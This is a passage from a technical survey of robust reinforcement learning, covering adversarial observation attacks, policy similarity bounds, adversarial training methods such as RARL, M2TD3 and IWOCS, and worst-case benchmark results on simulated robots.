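A heavier penalty didn't solve the problem. At the largest weight, the Hopper agent scored only 1,436 without any attack. Zhang and colleagues instead alternated between training the agent and the adversary, and gave the agent a network with memory. Under the strongest attack, this agent scored 716 in Ant and 2,485 in HalfCheetah. Adding a similar penalty raised the scores to 3,765 and 4,806. The penalty therefore still helps against learned attacks, but it works better when combined with other defences.

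Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, made the search for attacks easier by treating a corrupted observation as a change of policy. Showing ŝ in state s has the same effect as replacing π(· | s) with π(· | ŝ). They proved that at least one worst-case attack pushes the policy as far in some direction as the permitted set allows. Their attacker therefore learns only the direction, and a separate step searches for an observation that pushes the policy that way. In an Atari game the direction consists of at most 18 numbers, one for each action, while the network's input has 28,224. This attack outperformed earlier ones in Atari and MuJoCo. The damage depends on the direction as well as the distance of the push, but the bound uses only how far the adversary can push the policy.

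All these attacks keep each observation within a small box around the true one. According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the best defences based on diffusion models can already withstand such attacks even when the box is large. If an attack moves an observation outside the box, the observation is no longer in B(s) and the bound does not apply.

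An agent can also be robust without a smooth network. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies an agent that tracks which true states are consistent with its history and takes the action with the best worst-case value over them. The original method uses this worst-case reasoning both to learn values and to choose actions. The paper tests the two uses separately on a tabular grid, a continuous grid and CartPole, and finds that most of the protection came from choosing actions this way at test time. The worst-case value update, which is not a contraction in general, added a smaller gain on the tabular grid and no measurable gain on the continuous grid. The test-time rule requires a search at every decision. It also made the agent too cautious on the tabular grid when there was no attacker, and it relied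 on knowing the true dynamics in the two continuous tasks.

### Copying actions from a similar state

The other kind of bound concerns a new environment. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy similarity metric between states x and y, which may belong to different environments:

d(x, y) = dist(π*(x), π*(y)) + γ W(d)(next states from x, next states from y).

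Here π* is the optimal policy in each environment, and dist measures how far its actions differ between the two, using total variation distance when actions are discrete. W(d) is the smallest average distance between possible next states over all ways of pairing them. In a deterministic environment with deterministic policies, d is a discounted count of the steps at which the two optimal policies act differently.

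The main test is a game in which an agent moves right and must jump at an exact distance from an obstacle. Two screens with the obstacle in different places have d = 0 if the agent is equally far from it in both. If the agent should jump in 10 steps on one screen and in 11 on the other, the actions differ at two steps, and d is 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99¹¹, or about 1.80, at γ = 0.99.

Now suppose an agent in a new environment finds, for each state y, the most similar state x̃ in the old one and copies the optimal action from there. Agarwal and colleagues prove that

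expected discounted sum of distances between copied and optimal actions ≤ (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) × d(x̃, y),

where y is the starting state. At γ = 0.99 the left side can't exceed 100 and the factor on the right is 199, so d must be below about 0.5 for the bound to be informative. A single mismatched action has to be at least 69 steps away.

This bound limits differences in actions, not lost return. A wrong action can lower the return by up to 200 R_max, so a bound on return derived from this one beats the trivial limit only if d is below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), or 0.005. A single mismatch must then be at least 527 steps away. In practice, the guarantee is useful mainly when d is zero and the copied policy is optimal. Computing d also requires the optimal policy in the new environment, which is what the agent is trying to find. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme is impractical.

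They use the metric as a training signal instead. An additional loss trains the network to represent two states similarly when the d between them is small and differently otherwise, in the hope that this carries over to unseen tasks, though the theorem doesn't cover this transfer.

In the jumping game, they compute the metric exactly, by dynamic programming on optimal trajectories. The agent learns from 18 tasks by imitating optimal actions and is then tested on 268 new ones. The table gives the percentage of new tasks it solves, averaged over 100 runs. The "wide" training tasks surround most of the test tasks, while the "narrow" ones require the agent to extrapolate.

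| Training method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and a weight penalty | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Policy similarity | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Randomly altered images | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Altered images and policy similarity | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

The loss used to learn the representation matters as much as the metric. With a different loss, an agent using the same metric solved only 17.5 percent of the wide tasks, fewer than with altered images alone.

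Agarwal and colleagues also computed the metric from policies that take the wrong action up to 40 percent of the time, and the results were still close to the best. At that error rate, the distance between a state that calls for a jump and one that doesn't falls from 1 to 0.2 but stays above the distance between two states that both call for a jump. At 50 percent, all these distances are zero, and the method stops helping. The network evidently needs the metric to rank pairs of states correctly, and the exact values the theorem uses matter much less.

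In a control problem with a linear policy, some inputs predicted the right action during training but not afterwards. After training states separated by a distance close to zero were merged, the policy ignored those inputs and was nearly optimal in new environments.

The third test uses simulated robots with unrelated videos playing in the background. The optimal policies are unknown, so Agarwal and colleagues approximate the metric using policies that an existing method, DrQ, learned in 500,000 steps. Training uses two videos and testing uses 30 others. With the metric, the average score in a walking task over five runs rose from 549 to 789. Part of this gain could come from the extra training behind the metric, but adding the metric still helped when DrQ started from those same learned policies, raising the score from 709 to 829.

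### A finite set of policies

An agent can also keep several policies and switch between them as attacks change. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) measures such an agent by its regret over T episodes, which is the return the best single policy in hindsight would have earned minus the return the agent earned. The attacker may behave differently in each episode.

If regret is measured against every possible policy, no algorithm can guarantee regret that is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps and grows more slowly than T. This holds even when the adversary has only two permitted observations per state. But in the hard cases, the adversary makes states with very different dynamics and rewards hard to tell apart, and Liu and colleagues point out that the result may not apply to small perturbations of a smoothly behaving robot.

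With a finite set of K policies, the agent can treat each one as a slot machine and use a standard algorithm to learn which pays best. For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, its average regret is at most

2H √(K log K / T) + gap.

The gap is the most that the best possible policy can gain over the best policy in the set, whatever the attacker does. With K = 5 and H = 1,000, about 3,200 episodes reduce the first term to a tenth of the largest possible return, regardless of network size.

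Liu and colleagues use the deterministic policies to prove that some finite set has a gap of zero. But these policies may depend on the whole history of observations and actions, and there are about (SA)ᴴ histories. For the 5 by 5 grid with four moves and H = 10, a policy has to specify an action for each of 10²⁰ histories. Even with a set of 10²⁰ policies, it would take about 2 × 10²⁴ episodes to bring the first term down to a tenth of the largest return.

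In practice they build a small set by training policies one after another, looking for policies that no mixture of the earlier ones can match against every attacker. In MuJoCo this improved returns both with and without attacks. They also show that some problems need a large set. For a small set of networks, nobody can calculate the gap, because it depends on the best response to every possible attacker.

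### Why a penalty can work when the bound is vacuous

An upper bound of 20,000 on a loss that can't exceed 200 doesn't explain why penalised agents lose so little, but it may still identify the right quantity to reduce. Achiam and colleagues faced a similar problem when they used their theorem to control how much a policy changes in each training update. For discount factors near 1, the theoretical penalty was so steep that learning would have taken very small steps, so they set a fixed limit on the change instead. The resulting method trained simulated robots successfully.

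But researchers had reasons besides the bound to try such a penalty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that similar smoothness penalties already existed in image classification, and that another group had used one to improve generalisation in reinforcement learning. The bound also gives no reason to expect the penalty to improve return in Humanoid without an attack, which rose from 5,271 to 6,401, because it only compares the same agent's return with and without an attack.

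A more convincing explanation separates how often the adversary changes an action from how much each change reduces the return. Suppose the values of the best and worst actions in any state differ by at most c when the agent follows its usual policy afterwards. An identity that Achiam and colleagues use then limits the loss to cD/(1 − γ). In the pit example c is 200, so the limit is again 20,000D. If the agent can recover from any mistake with a loss of only 1, then c is 1 and the limit is 100D, so a distance of 0.1 reduces the return by at most 10. Reducing D is then worthwhile even when it stays far above 0.01.

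The MuJoCo scores fit this explanation. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, while HalfCheetah can keep going after a bad movement. Under the learned attack, the penalised agent kept 29 percent of its score in Hopper and 83 percent in HalfCheetah, even though the HalfCheetah adversary could make changes twice as large. The evidence is still weak because there are only four tasks, and their robots and rewards differ.

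*Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) reports a driving test that supports the same conclusion. All the agents score about 22 without an attack. RADIAL, an agent trained with a smoothness penalty, changed its action in only 5 percent of attempted attacks, but its score fell to 4.2. One of the paper's own agents changed its action in 60 percent of attempts and still scored 20.1. With about six attempts per episode, at most 30 percent of RADIAL's episodes could include a changed action, so if scores can't be negative, the 4.2 presumably covers only episodes in which an attack succeeded. Even so, the agent whose actions changed least often lost the most when they did change.

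Belaire and colleagues therefore train agents to minimise regret, defined as the difference between a policy's value without and with an adversary. This is essentially the loss that the similarity bound limits. Minimising the worst-case regret directly would require a search over adversaries, so they use a simpler measure. At each step, they take the reward the agent expects from its action in the observed state, subtract the lowest reward that action could earn in any nearby state, and add up these differences. In Hopper, random noise with a radius of 0.15 lowered the score of an agent trained this way from 3,473 to 3,415, and that of an agent trained against Sun and colleagues' attack from 3,449 to 1,564. Random noise is a weak test, though, and the simpler measure counts only immediate rewards. A wrong turn that loses no reward now but leads to a pit ten steps later adds nothing to the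 sum when the agent makes it.

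## What deep robust algorithms keep of the tabular theory

Researchers who want a robust simulated robot rarely use the algorithms that the theorems cover. Most train a neural network against an adversary or on many variants of the simulator. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods that learn only from the nominal environment, such as robust fitted Q-iteration, from methods that may train on any environment in the uncertainty set. It describes the nominal methods as better founded mathematically but weaker in practice, because they can't use data from the other environments.

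### Ranges of masses and frictions

Practical uncertainty sets usually consist of ranges for a few physical constants. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness …*, built 19 tasks this way, with one to three constants each. In one, Hopper's friction and torso mass both range from 0.1 to 3. A constant such as torso mass has the same value in every state, so these sets are not rectangular.

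With ten values for each constant, the set contains 100 robots. The smallest rectangular set around them lets the adversary pick one of the 100 separately for each state-action pair, so the discretized Hopper has 100 to the power of 2.7 trillion combinations. A guarantee for the rectangular set would also hold for the 100 robots, but it would be pessimistic, like the 20-minute bound for the cyclist in a steady wind. Planning for only the 100 robots is more realistic but gives up efficient planning, since Li's hardness result already applies to two robots.

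The training data also differ. Most of the sample-complexity theorems assume data from the nominal environment, but a simulator lets the designer set any permitted mass or friction, which can make learning far easier. If the designer sets the probability of moving forward to 1 in the corridor whose last room the agent almost never reaches, the agent gets there every time, and the lower bound of He and colleagues no longer applies.

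The designer must assume, as Tanabe and colleagues state explicitly, that the real environment matches some setting in the simulated range and keeps it for a whole episode. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) criticises earlier adversarial methods for relying on a well-chosen range. Even the standard robot can fall outside it. Hopper's usual torso mass is 3.53, so a policy with the best possible worst-case performance over masses from 0.1 to 3 has no guarantee for the ordinary Hopper.

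### Training against a second agent

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, RARL. A second neural network, the adversary, applies forces to the robot, such as to the foot in Hopper, and receives the negative of the agent's reward. Pinto and colleagues reason that many modelling errors act like extra forces; higher friction, for example, acts like a force at the point of contact. Training alternates between improving the agent against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed agent.

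RARL keeps the game between agent and adversary, and it also keeps s-rectangularity. The adversary can choose a different force in each state, but it chooses at the same time as the agent and so can't tailor the force to the agent's action. RARL drops the exact minimum in each state. Pinto and colleagues avoid solving for an equilibrium at every iteration because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of actions. They rely on alternating between training the agent and training the adversary to find one, and report that very large forces make learning unstable.

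*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL) trained 50 policies per task. Without any disturbance, the best RARL policy scored 5,444 in HalfCheetah, compared with 5,093 for ordinary training, and 5,854 in Walker2d, compared with 5,418. In Hopper the two were about equal. RARL policies also performed better when the experimenters changed the robot's mass or the friction, or trained a new adversary against the finished policy.

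### Failure in a system with one state variable

If alternating training fails on a robot, the cause could be the network, the large state space or the alternation itself. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, removed the first two. They studied linear systems with quadratic costs, for which control theory provides the exact solution. In their smallest example, the state is a single number x, and

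x_next = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w,

where u is the agent's action and w is the disturbance. At each step the agent pays x² + u² − 2.0736w². The adversary tries to maximise this cost, so the last term discourages large disturbances, though nothing forbids them.

The agent's policy is u = −Kx and the adversary's is w = −Lx, so each has one parameter to learn. Each step multiplies the state by 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L, and the system is stable if this factor is between −1 and 1. At the equilibrium, K is −5.50, L is 0.88 and the factor is 0.36.

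Suppose training starts at K = −4.6 and L = 0. The factor is 0.63, so the system looks safe. But as the adversary trains against this policy, it keeps raising L, and at L = 2.47 the factor reaches 1 and the state stops shrinking. This happens even with tiny steps and exact gradients, because the starting policy amplifies disturbances so much that the adversary's gain always exceeds its penalty.

For this system, the condition that rules out such starting policies works out to

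0.104 × √(1 + K²) / (1 − |2.7 + 0.45K|) < 1,

for values of K that are stable without a disturbance. The left side is 1.33 at K = −4.6 and 0.75 at the equilibrium.

Alternation can fail even from a start that meets the condition. At K = −6.6, the left side is 0.95, and the adversary's best response is L = −2.56. An agent that trains long enough against this fixed adversary learns to exploit it. The adversary's disturbance contributes −13.6x² to the agent's cost, so the agent benefits when the state grows. Near K = −2.9, the state no longer shrinks and the agent's net cost is about −4x² per step. Training therefore drives the system toward instability.

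RARL limits the adversary's force, so this exact runaway can't happen there, but an agent can still overfit to a fixed opponent. Zhang, Hu and Başar's remedy is to train the adversary to its best response after every small update to the agent. They prove that this converges to the equilibrium from any starting point that meets the condition. They also give a method for finding one, but leave nonlinear systems to future work.

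### More than one adversary

Gradient training can also stop at a pair of policies that is not an equilibrium. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) describes two attempts to prevent this. Kamalaruban and colleagues (2020) add noise to the training of both players so they learn mixtures of policies. Vinitsky and colleagues (2020) train the agent against a population of adversaries. An agent that only meets an opponent pushing from the left may learn to lean left, which fails against a push from the right.

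Training against a population of adversaries replaces the minimum over the whole uncertainty set with a minimum or an average over a few learned attacks. The agent's return against these attacks is only an upper bound on its worst-case return, as in any test against chosen disturbances.

### How M2TD3 updates its values

M2TD3, the method of Tanabe and colleagues, changes the agent and the adversary at the same time. They illustrate why with a simple game. In one case of it, the agent chooses x to maximise y² − x² + 3xy, and the adversary chooses y to minimise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If they take turns choosing their best responses, starting from y = 1, x becomes 1.5, y becomes −2.25, and both values keep moving further from zero. If both instead move at the same time, each by a tenth of the slope, their distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 15 percent per step.

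In the main version of M2TD3, the adversary picks a vector ω of physical constants. The critic Q(s, a, ω) estimates the return when the constants stay at ω, and the actor μ is a deterministic policy that doesn't observe ω. Training repeats these steps:

1. At the start of an episode, the algorithm draws ω at random, sets the simulator accordingly, and stores each transition together with ω.
2. It draws 100 stored transitions and fits the critic to the targets r + γQ(s′, μ(s′), ω), using the stored ω. Like TD3, the standard learner it extends, it uses the lower of two critics' estimates.
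3. At every other step, it averages Q(s, μ(s), ω̂) over the sampled states for each of five candidate worst cases ω̂, and selects the candidate with the lowest average.
4. It moves the policy's weights to raise this average and the selected candidate to lower it.
5. It replaces candidates that are too close to another or rarely the worst, and draws future episodes increasingly from the neighbourhood of the candidates.

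Robust value iteration instead takes the minimum inside the update, separately for each state-action pair:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · min over ω of E_ω[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

For a fixed policy and a fixed ω, M2TD3's critic performs ordinary policy evaluation, with no minimum over ω. In the tabular case, this evaluation would be a contraction. M2TD3 minimizes over ω afterwards, using one ω for all states. In the cyclist example, M2TD3 would evaluate each wind direction for the whole trip, whereas robust value iteration would let the wind change direction during the trip.

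The average in step 3 can lead M2TD3 to choose the wrong ω. Suppose a light robot earns a return of 10 from the starting state and 40 from every other state, while a heavy robot earns 20 from every state. If the starting state makes up a tenth of the stored data, the average is 37 for the light robot and 20 for the heavy one. M2TD3 would then train the policy on the heavy robot, although the light one does worse from the starting state. Tanabe and colleagues acknowledge that the stored states follow a different distribution from the one in their objective.

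The deterministic policy is another restriction. In the earlier example where the adversary decides at the start which of two actions is good, a deterministic policy without memory has a worst-case return of 0, compared with 2.37 for choosing at random.

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson classify M2TD3 as a form of robust value iteration against an adversary that acts at every step. That description fits a variant with external forces, but not the main version, where the candidate constants don't depend on the state. The difference shows in a comparison with M3DDPG, which does minimise over the constants inside the update. When both used the same underlying learner, M2TD3 had a better worst-case score on 17 of the 19 tasks. Tanabe and colleagues ran these tests with the constants fixed during each episode, which suits M2TD3 because it was designed for that case.

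Using several candidates also helped. With the pole's mass unknown in InvertedPendulum, the worst-case score rose from 577 with one candidate to 822 with five and 907 with ten.

### Averaging over the set

Domain randomization draws new constants for each episode and trains an ordinary agent on the result. It keeps the uncertainty set but drops the worst case, because it maximises average return. Tanabe and colleagues compared it with the adversarial methods. These worst-case scores come from testing ten values of each constant, averaged over ten training runs:

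| Task and uncertain constants | Ordinary TD3 | RARL | M3DDPG | Domain randomization | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, two masses | 1,590 | −1,770 | −250 | 1,640 | 4,130 |
| HalfCheetah, friction | −340 | −550 | −130 | 3,190 | 3,140 |
| HalfCheetah, friction, narrower range | 30 | −520 | 1,260 | 6,760 | 5,270 |
| Hopper, friction and mass | 210 | 334 | 258 | 468 | 533 |
| InvertedPendulum, pole mass | 24 | 153 | 109 | 318 | 822 |

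The scores are too old to rank today's methods, but they show that a worst-case method can fall short of its own objective. Domain randomization had a better worst case than M2TD3 on six of the 19 tasks. On the narrower HalfCheetah task the gap was 1,490 points, so M2TD3 was at least that far below the best possible worst case. Tanabe and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of max-min optimisation.

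In InvertedPendulum, domain randomization and M2TD3 had almost the same average score (932 and 966), but their worst-case scores were 318 and 822. An average can be high even when the agent fails in a small part of the range.

RARL did much worse in Tanabe and colleagues' experiments than Pinto and colleagues had reported. Tanabe and colleagues used a different learner and had the adversary set physical constants instead of applying forces. A version with the original learner also scored poorly, so the change of learner alone doesn't explain the gap.

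### Estimated worst-case dynamics and penalties

An ordinary learner can also become robust, with no change to its algorithm, if the simulator generates estimated worst-case transitions. *RRLS* attributes this approach to Wang and colleagues (2023).

A simple way to approximate the worst case is to draw two next states and keep the one with the lower estimated value. An action that fails 10 percent of the time then fails 19 percent of the time, close to the 19.5 percent maximum in a chi-square set of radius 0.1. This preserves the tabular premise that disturbances come from nominal samples, so it never creates new outcomes. But the simulator has to return to the same state for the second draw, and the value estimates have to rank the outcomes correctly. In a deterministic simulator both draws are identical, so the method has no effect unless the designer adds noise.

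Kumar and colleagues derived a formula for the worst-case dynamics in a 2023 paper. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson report that the worst case is a rank-one change to the nominal transitions, so the change in the probability of moving from a state-action pair to a next state is the product of one number for the pair and one for the next state. A table then needs SA + S numbers to describe the adversary instead of S²A, but SA + S is still 2.8 trillion for the discretized Hopper.

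Regularisation, which adds a penalty to the objective, can make the adversary unnecessary. Suppose an adversary can change the rewards of the actions in a state by amounts whose squares add up to at most β². The worst average reward of a policy π is then

Σ π(a)R(a) − β √(Σ π(a)²).

With rewards of 1 and 0.9 and β = 0.5, always taking the better action guarantees 0.50, and choosing at random guarantees 0.60. An agent trained with this penalty on only nominal data therefore learns to randomise as if it faced the adversary.

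Derman and colleagues (2021) and Eysenbach and Levine (2022) proved links between regularisation and robust MDPs. Eysenbach and Levine's result covers SAC, which rewards randomness in the policy. These forms of regularisation protect against changes in rewards or dynamics, unlike those that smooth a policy over nearby observations.

The drawback is that the penalty determines the uncertainty set, so a designer who wants protection against torso masses from 0.1 to 3 can't easily find a matching penalty. Penalties for uncertain transitions can also depend on the values of all states, as in Kumar and colleagues' earlier work.

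### IWOCS: a sequence of ordinary problems

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson avoid simultaneous training altogether. Their method, Incremental Worst-Case Search (IWOCS), works as follows:

1. It solves the ordinary problem for one choice of dynamics and stores the optimal action values.
2. For each state-action pair, it takes the lowest of the optimal values stored so far. The candidate policy picks the action for which this number is highest.
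3. It searches the uncertainty set for the dynamics under which the candidate does worst from the starting state.
4. If the candidate's return there matches the predicted value, it stops. Otherwise it solves the ordinary problem for those dynamics, stores the new values and returns to step 2.

Deep robust algorithms take their justification from the tabular theory. If the uncertainty set is rectangular and policies depend only on the current state, an adversary gains nothing by changing the dynamics during an episode. The best worst-case return also equals the lowest optimal return of any model in the set, so an algorithm can find it by solving ordinary reinforcement learning problems.

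The predicted values never rise as IWOCS adds dynamics, and they never fall below the robust values, so they converge, though not necessarily to the robust values. They would converge to the robust values if the stored dynamics came to fill the whole uncertainty set, but the search in step 3 is a heuristic and may return dynamics that are already stored. The argument also requires exact solutions to the ordinary problems and an accurate search.

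Without rectangularity, the prediction can be badly wrong. In the earlier example, the adversary decides at the outset which of two actions is good. With γ = 0.9, the optimal values for either choice are 4.74 for the good action and 3.84 for the bad one. After solving both problems, IWOCS predicts 3.84 for each action. Its policy then picks one of them, and its worst-case return is 0. Each stored value is computed as if the agent will know which action is good from the next visit onwards, but an agent following the combined policy never learns this.

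The two requirements conflict. On the 5 by 5 grid, a rectangular set with only two options per state-action pair contains 2¹⁰⁰ different dynamics, so the set is far too large to fill. A set built from a grid of values for two physical constants contains only 100, but the justification fails for that set.

In a small test on a windy grid, IWOCS found the worst case after two iterations and reached the same value as robust value iteration. One number sets the wind in all three corridors, so this uncertainty set isn't rectangular either. But the strongest wind is worst in every corridor, so letting the adversary choose the wind separately for each corridor gives the same worst case.

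The deep version trains a SAC agent for each choice of dynamics. It also learns to predict the next state in each environment, and ignores an agent's values wherever the prediction error is large. Where no agent's values are usable, it follows a policy trained with domain randomization. It searches for the worst case with an evolutionary algorithm, or over a grid in a variant.

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson tested IWOCS on 11 of Tanabe and colleagues' tasks with the same total number of training steps. They scaled worst-case scores so that ordinary TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1. IWOCS averaged 1.88 with evolutionary search and 2.04 with grid search, compared with 0.70 for domain randomization and 0 for RARL. Much of the grid-search version's lead comes from two Hopper tasks, where it scored 6.52 and 4.94. Without them, its average is 1.22. It scored below 0.3 on the two Ant tasks.

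In the humanoid stand-up task, four of the ten runs stopped after one iteration because the search returned the same dynamics again. For these runs, the paper lists two conflicting scores for the new policy under those dynamics, one between 138,000 and 158,000 and the other 56,700, which is exactly the default policy's score. This may be a misprint, or the combined policy may have been following the default policy almost everywhere. If so, the extra training did not improve the worst case in those runs.

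| Method | Uncertainty set | Training data | Treatment of the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust value iteration | Rectangular | None, if the dynamics are known | Exact minimum for each state-action pair |
| RARL | Separate force in each state | Disturbed simulator | One learned adversary |
| Adversary populations | Separate force in each state | Disturbed simulator | Several learned adversaries |
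| M2TD3 | Constants fixed for an episode | Whole set | Gradient search from a few candidates |
| Estimated worst-case dynamics | Around the nominal dynamics | Nominal simulator with altered transitions | Estimate based on learned values |
| Regularisation | Determined by the penalty | Nominal environment | Penalty |
| Domain randomization | Constants fixed for an episode | Whole set | None |
| IWOCS, deep version | Constants fixed for an episode | Whole set | Search, then ordinary training |

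### Weaker adversaries and recent results

Alternating training is still used, for example with PPO in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025). It is also still unstable, and most remedies limit the adversary. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) note in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that in systems that are hard to stabilise, a strong adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy. QARL, the method in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023), rewards both players for randomness and gradually makes the adversary more rational during training.

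Excessive disturbances can damage a physical robot. *LiRA* (Kobayashi, 2024) automatically adjusts the adversary's strength so that a learned model of the robot doesn't lose too much accuracy. The disturbances are virtual forces in the robot's internal controller. With less than two hours of real-world data and no simulator, a four-legged robot learned a gait that responds to external forces.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced RACER, the newest of these methods, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*. They found that a RARL adversary keeps pushing the robot into states where it has already fallen and has little to learn. The adversary also makes the agent's two critics disagree, and because SAC uses the lower estimate, values come out too low. RACER penalises this disagreement and subtracts a measure of the robot's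 current risk, such as a low torso, from the adversary's reward. The two players' rewards then no longer sum to zero, so the agent isn't training for the worst case even in principle.

Wu and colleagues tested each finished agent against a new adversary trained specifically to defeat it. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs, with the best competing method for each task:

| Task | RACER | Best other adversarial method |
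|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 300 ± 47 | 258 ± 50 (RARL) |
| Hopper-Stand | 190 ± 191 | 153 ± 112 (RARL) |
| Cheetah-Run | 310 ± 27 | 293 ± 42 (QARL) |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498.5 ± 0.3 | 498.3 ± 0.6 (QARL) |

RACER has the highest mean score in every task, but none of its leads exceeds 1.4 standard errors. The original RARL, which is nine years old, came second in two of the four tasks. Wu and colleagues didn't test ordinary SAC against an adversary, so these scores can't show whether adversarial training improved the worst case.

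## What comparisons on high-dimensional benchmarks show

In a small tabular problem, researchers can compute a policy's worst-case return exactly. Nobody can do this for a simulated robot, so experimenters test the trained policy under some of the permitted disturbances and report the lowest return they find. That return is only an upper bound on the true worst-case return.

### Testing a finished policy

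Experimenters usually test robustness to changed dynamics by varying physical constants over a grid. Suppose Hopper's friction can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 3, and an experimenter tries ten evenly spaced values, including 1.39 and 1.71. If the robot scores 200 at frictions from 1.5 to 1.6 and 3,000 everywhere else, the experimenter will report a worst case of 3,000. Thirty evenly spaced values would reveal the failure, but trying thirty values for each of three uncertain constants would mean testing every trained agent in 27,000 settings.

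Sampling noise, by contrast, lowers the reported minimum. If a robot has the same true average return in 1,000 settings and single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 100, the lowest of 1,000 five-episode averages will typically be about 145 below the true average. The reported minimum is therefore a reliable upper bound on the worst-case return only if each setting is tested for enough episodes.

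Experimenters usually test robustness to corrupted observations by searching for a damaging attack, so the measured robustness depends on how good the search is. An Atari agent trained with the RADIAL method scored over 10,000 in RoadRunner under earlier attacks that could change each pixel by up to three levels out of 255. Sun and colleagues reduced its score to about 1,000 with a stronger attack under the same limit.

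*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) notes that a gradient search from one random start can miss the worst case, and repeats the search from five starts in a task with four agents on an 8 by 8 grid. Three training runs of its best method had similar average success rates under attack (94.6, 95.1 and 94.6 percent), but their success rates in the worst condition tested differed considerably (72.5, 75.8 and 84.2 percent).

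### Thousands of attackers per agent

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) ran the most thorough search for strong attackers so far, in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*. They trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, whereas earlier studies used between 30 and about 200. The attackers belong to three families and differ in training settings such as the learning rate. For one family, they tested 432 settings against each of six defences and selected the strongest 5 percent for each. These selections overlapped little between defences, so an attacker tuned against one agent can make another look more robust than it is.

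The next table gives each agent's return without an attack, followed by its return under the strongest attack found.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
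| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

SA-Reg is the smoothness penalty that Zhang and colleagues derived from the similarity bound. SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA alternate between training the agent and training an adversary. Andam and colleagues' own method, Advis, calculates how far an attack could shift the policy's action probabilities, then reweights ordinary training episodes to estimate the return under attack.

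In Walker2d, the PA-ATLA agent's measured robustness depended heavily on the choice of attack. Its lowest return was 4,701 against 600 attackers from one family and 1,624 against 432 attackers from another.

The SA-Reg results fit the earlier explanation that a smoothness penalty works best where the robot can recover from mistakes. SA-Reg kept 77 percent of its return in HalfCheetah, even though the attacker could make the largest changes there. In Hopper and Walker2d, where a fall ends the episode, it kept only 32 percent and 7 percent.

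WocaR-RL did much worse in the new test than in its original evaluation. The method learns worst-case values with a Bellman operator for attacked policies. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) reported that its worst-case return in Walker was 20 percent above PA-ATLA's, but in the new test it was nearly 90 percent below PA-ATLA's. Stronger attacks may explain part of the reversal, but Andam and colleagues also reimplemented every method and removed the smoothness penalty that earlier studies had added to several of them.

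Even these scores may be too high. Andam and colleagues summarise the returns under each attack by their interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters. If an attack reduced the return from 3,000 to 0 in one episode out of five, the interquartile mean would still be 3,000. They also used the same attackers to choose each method's settings and to produce the final scores. The ranking is also uncertain, because each method had three training runs and the standard deviations are large (about 2,100 for SA-Reg in Walker2d under one family of attacks).

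Searching this widely takes a lot of compute. According to *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), testing one method in one environment with 2,328 attackers takes about 1,382 CPU-hours. Testing eight methods takes 11,056 CPU-hours, or more than a year on a single processor core.

### Three uncertain constants per robot

The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS) was an early attempt to standardise tests of changed dynamics. In 2024, Zouitine and colleagues used it to compare five algorithms on five simulated robots. The algorithms were ordinary TD3, domain randomization, RARL, M2TD3 and NR-MDP, in which an adversary mixes its own action into the agent's. Each robot had three uncertain constants, which for Hopper were friction, torso mass and thigh mass. The team trained each algorithm ten times for 5 million steps, then ran five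 episodes at every point of an evenly spaced grid of these constants.

| Worst return on the grid | TD3 | Domain randomization | RARL | NR-MDP | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −124 | 20 | 960 | −745 | 2,323 |
| HalfCheetah | −546 | 2,211 | −212 | −819 | 2,032 |
| Hopper | 69 | 245 | 170 | 6 | 274 |
| HumanoidStandup | 64,577 | 64,887 | 67,822 | 48,318 | 71,901 |
| Walker | 114 | 1,318 | 360 | 16 | 2,214 |

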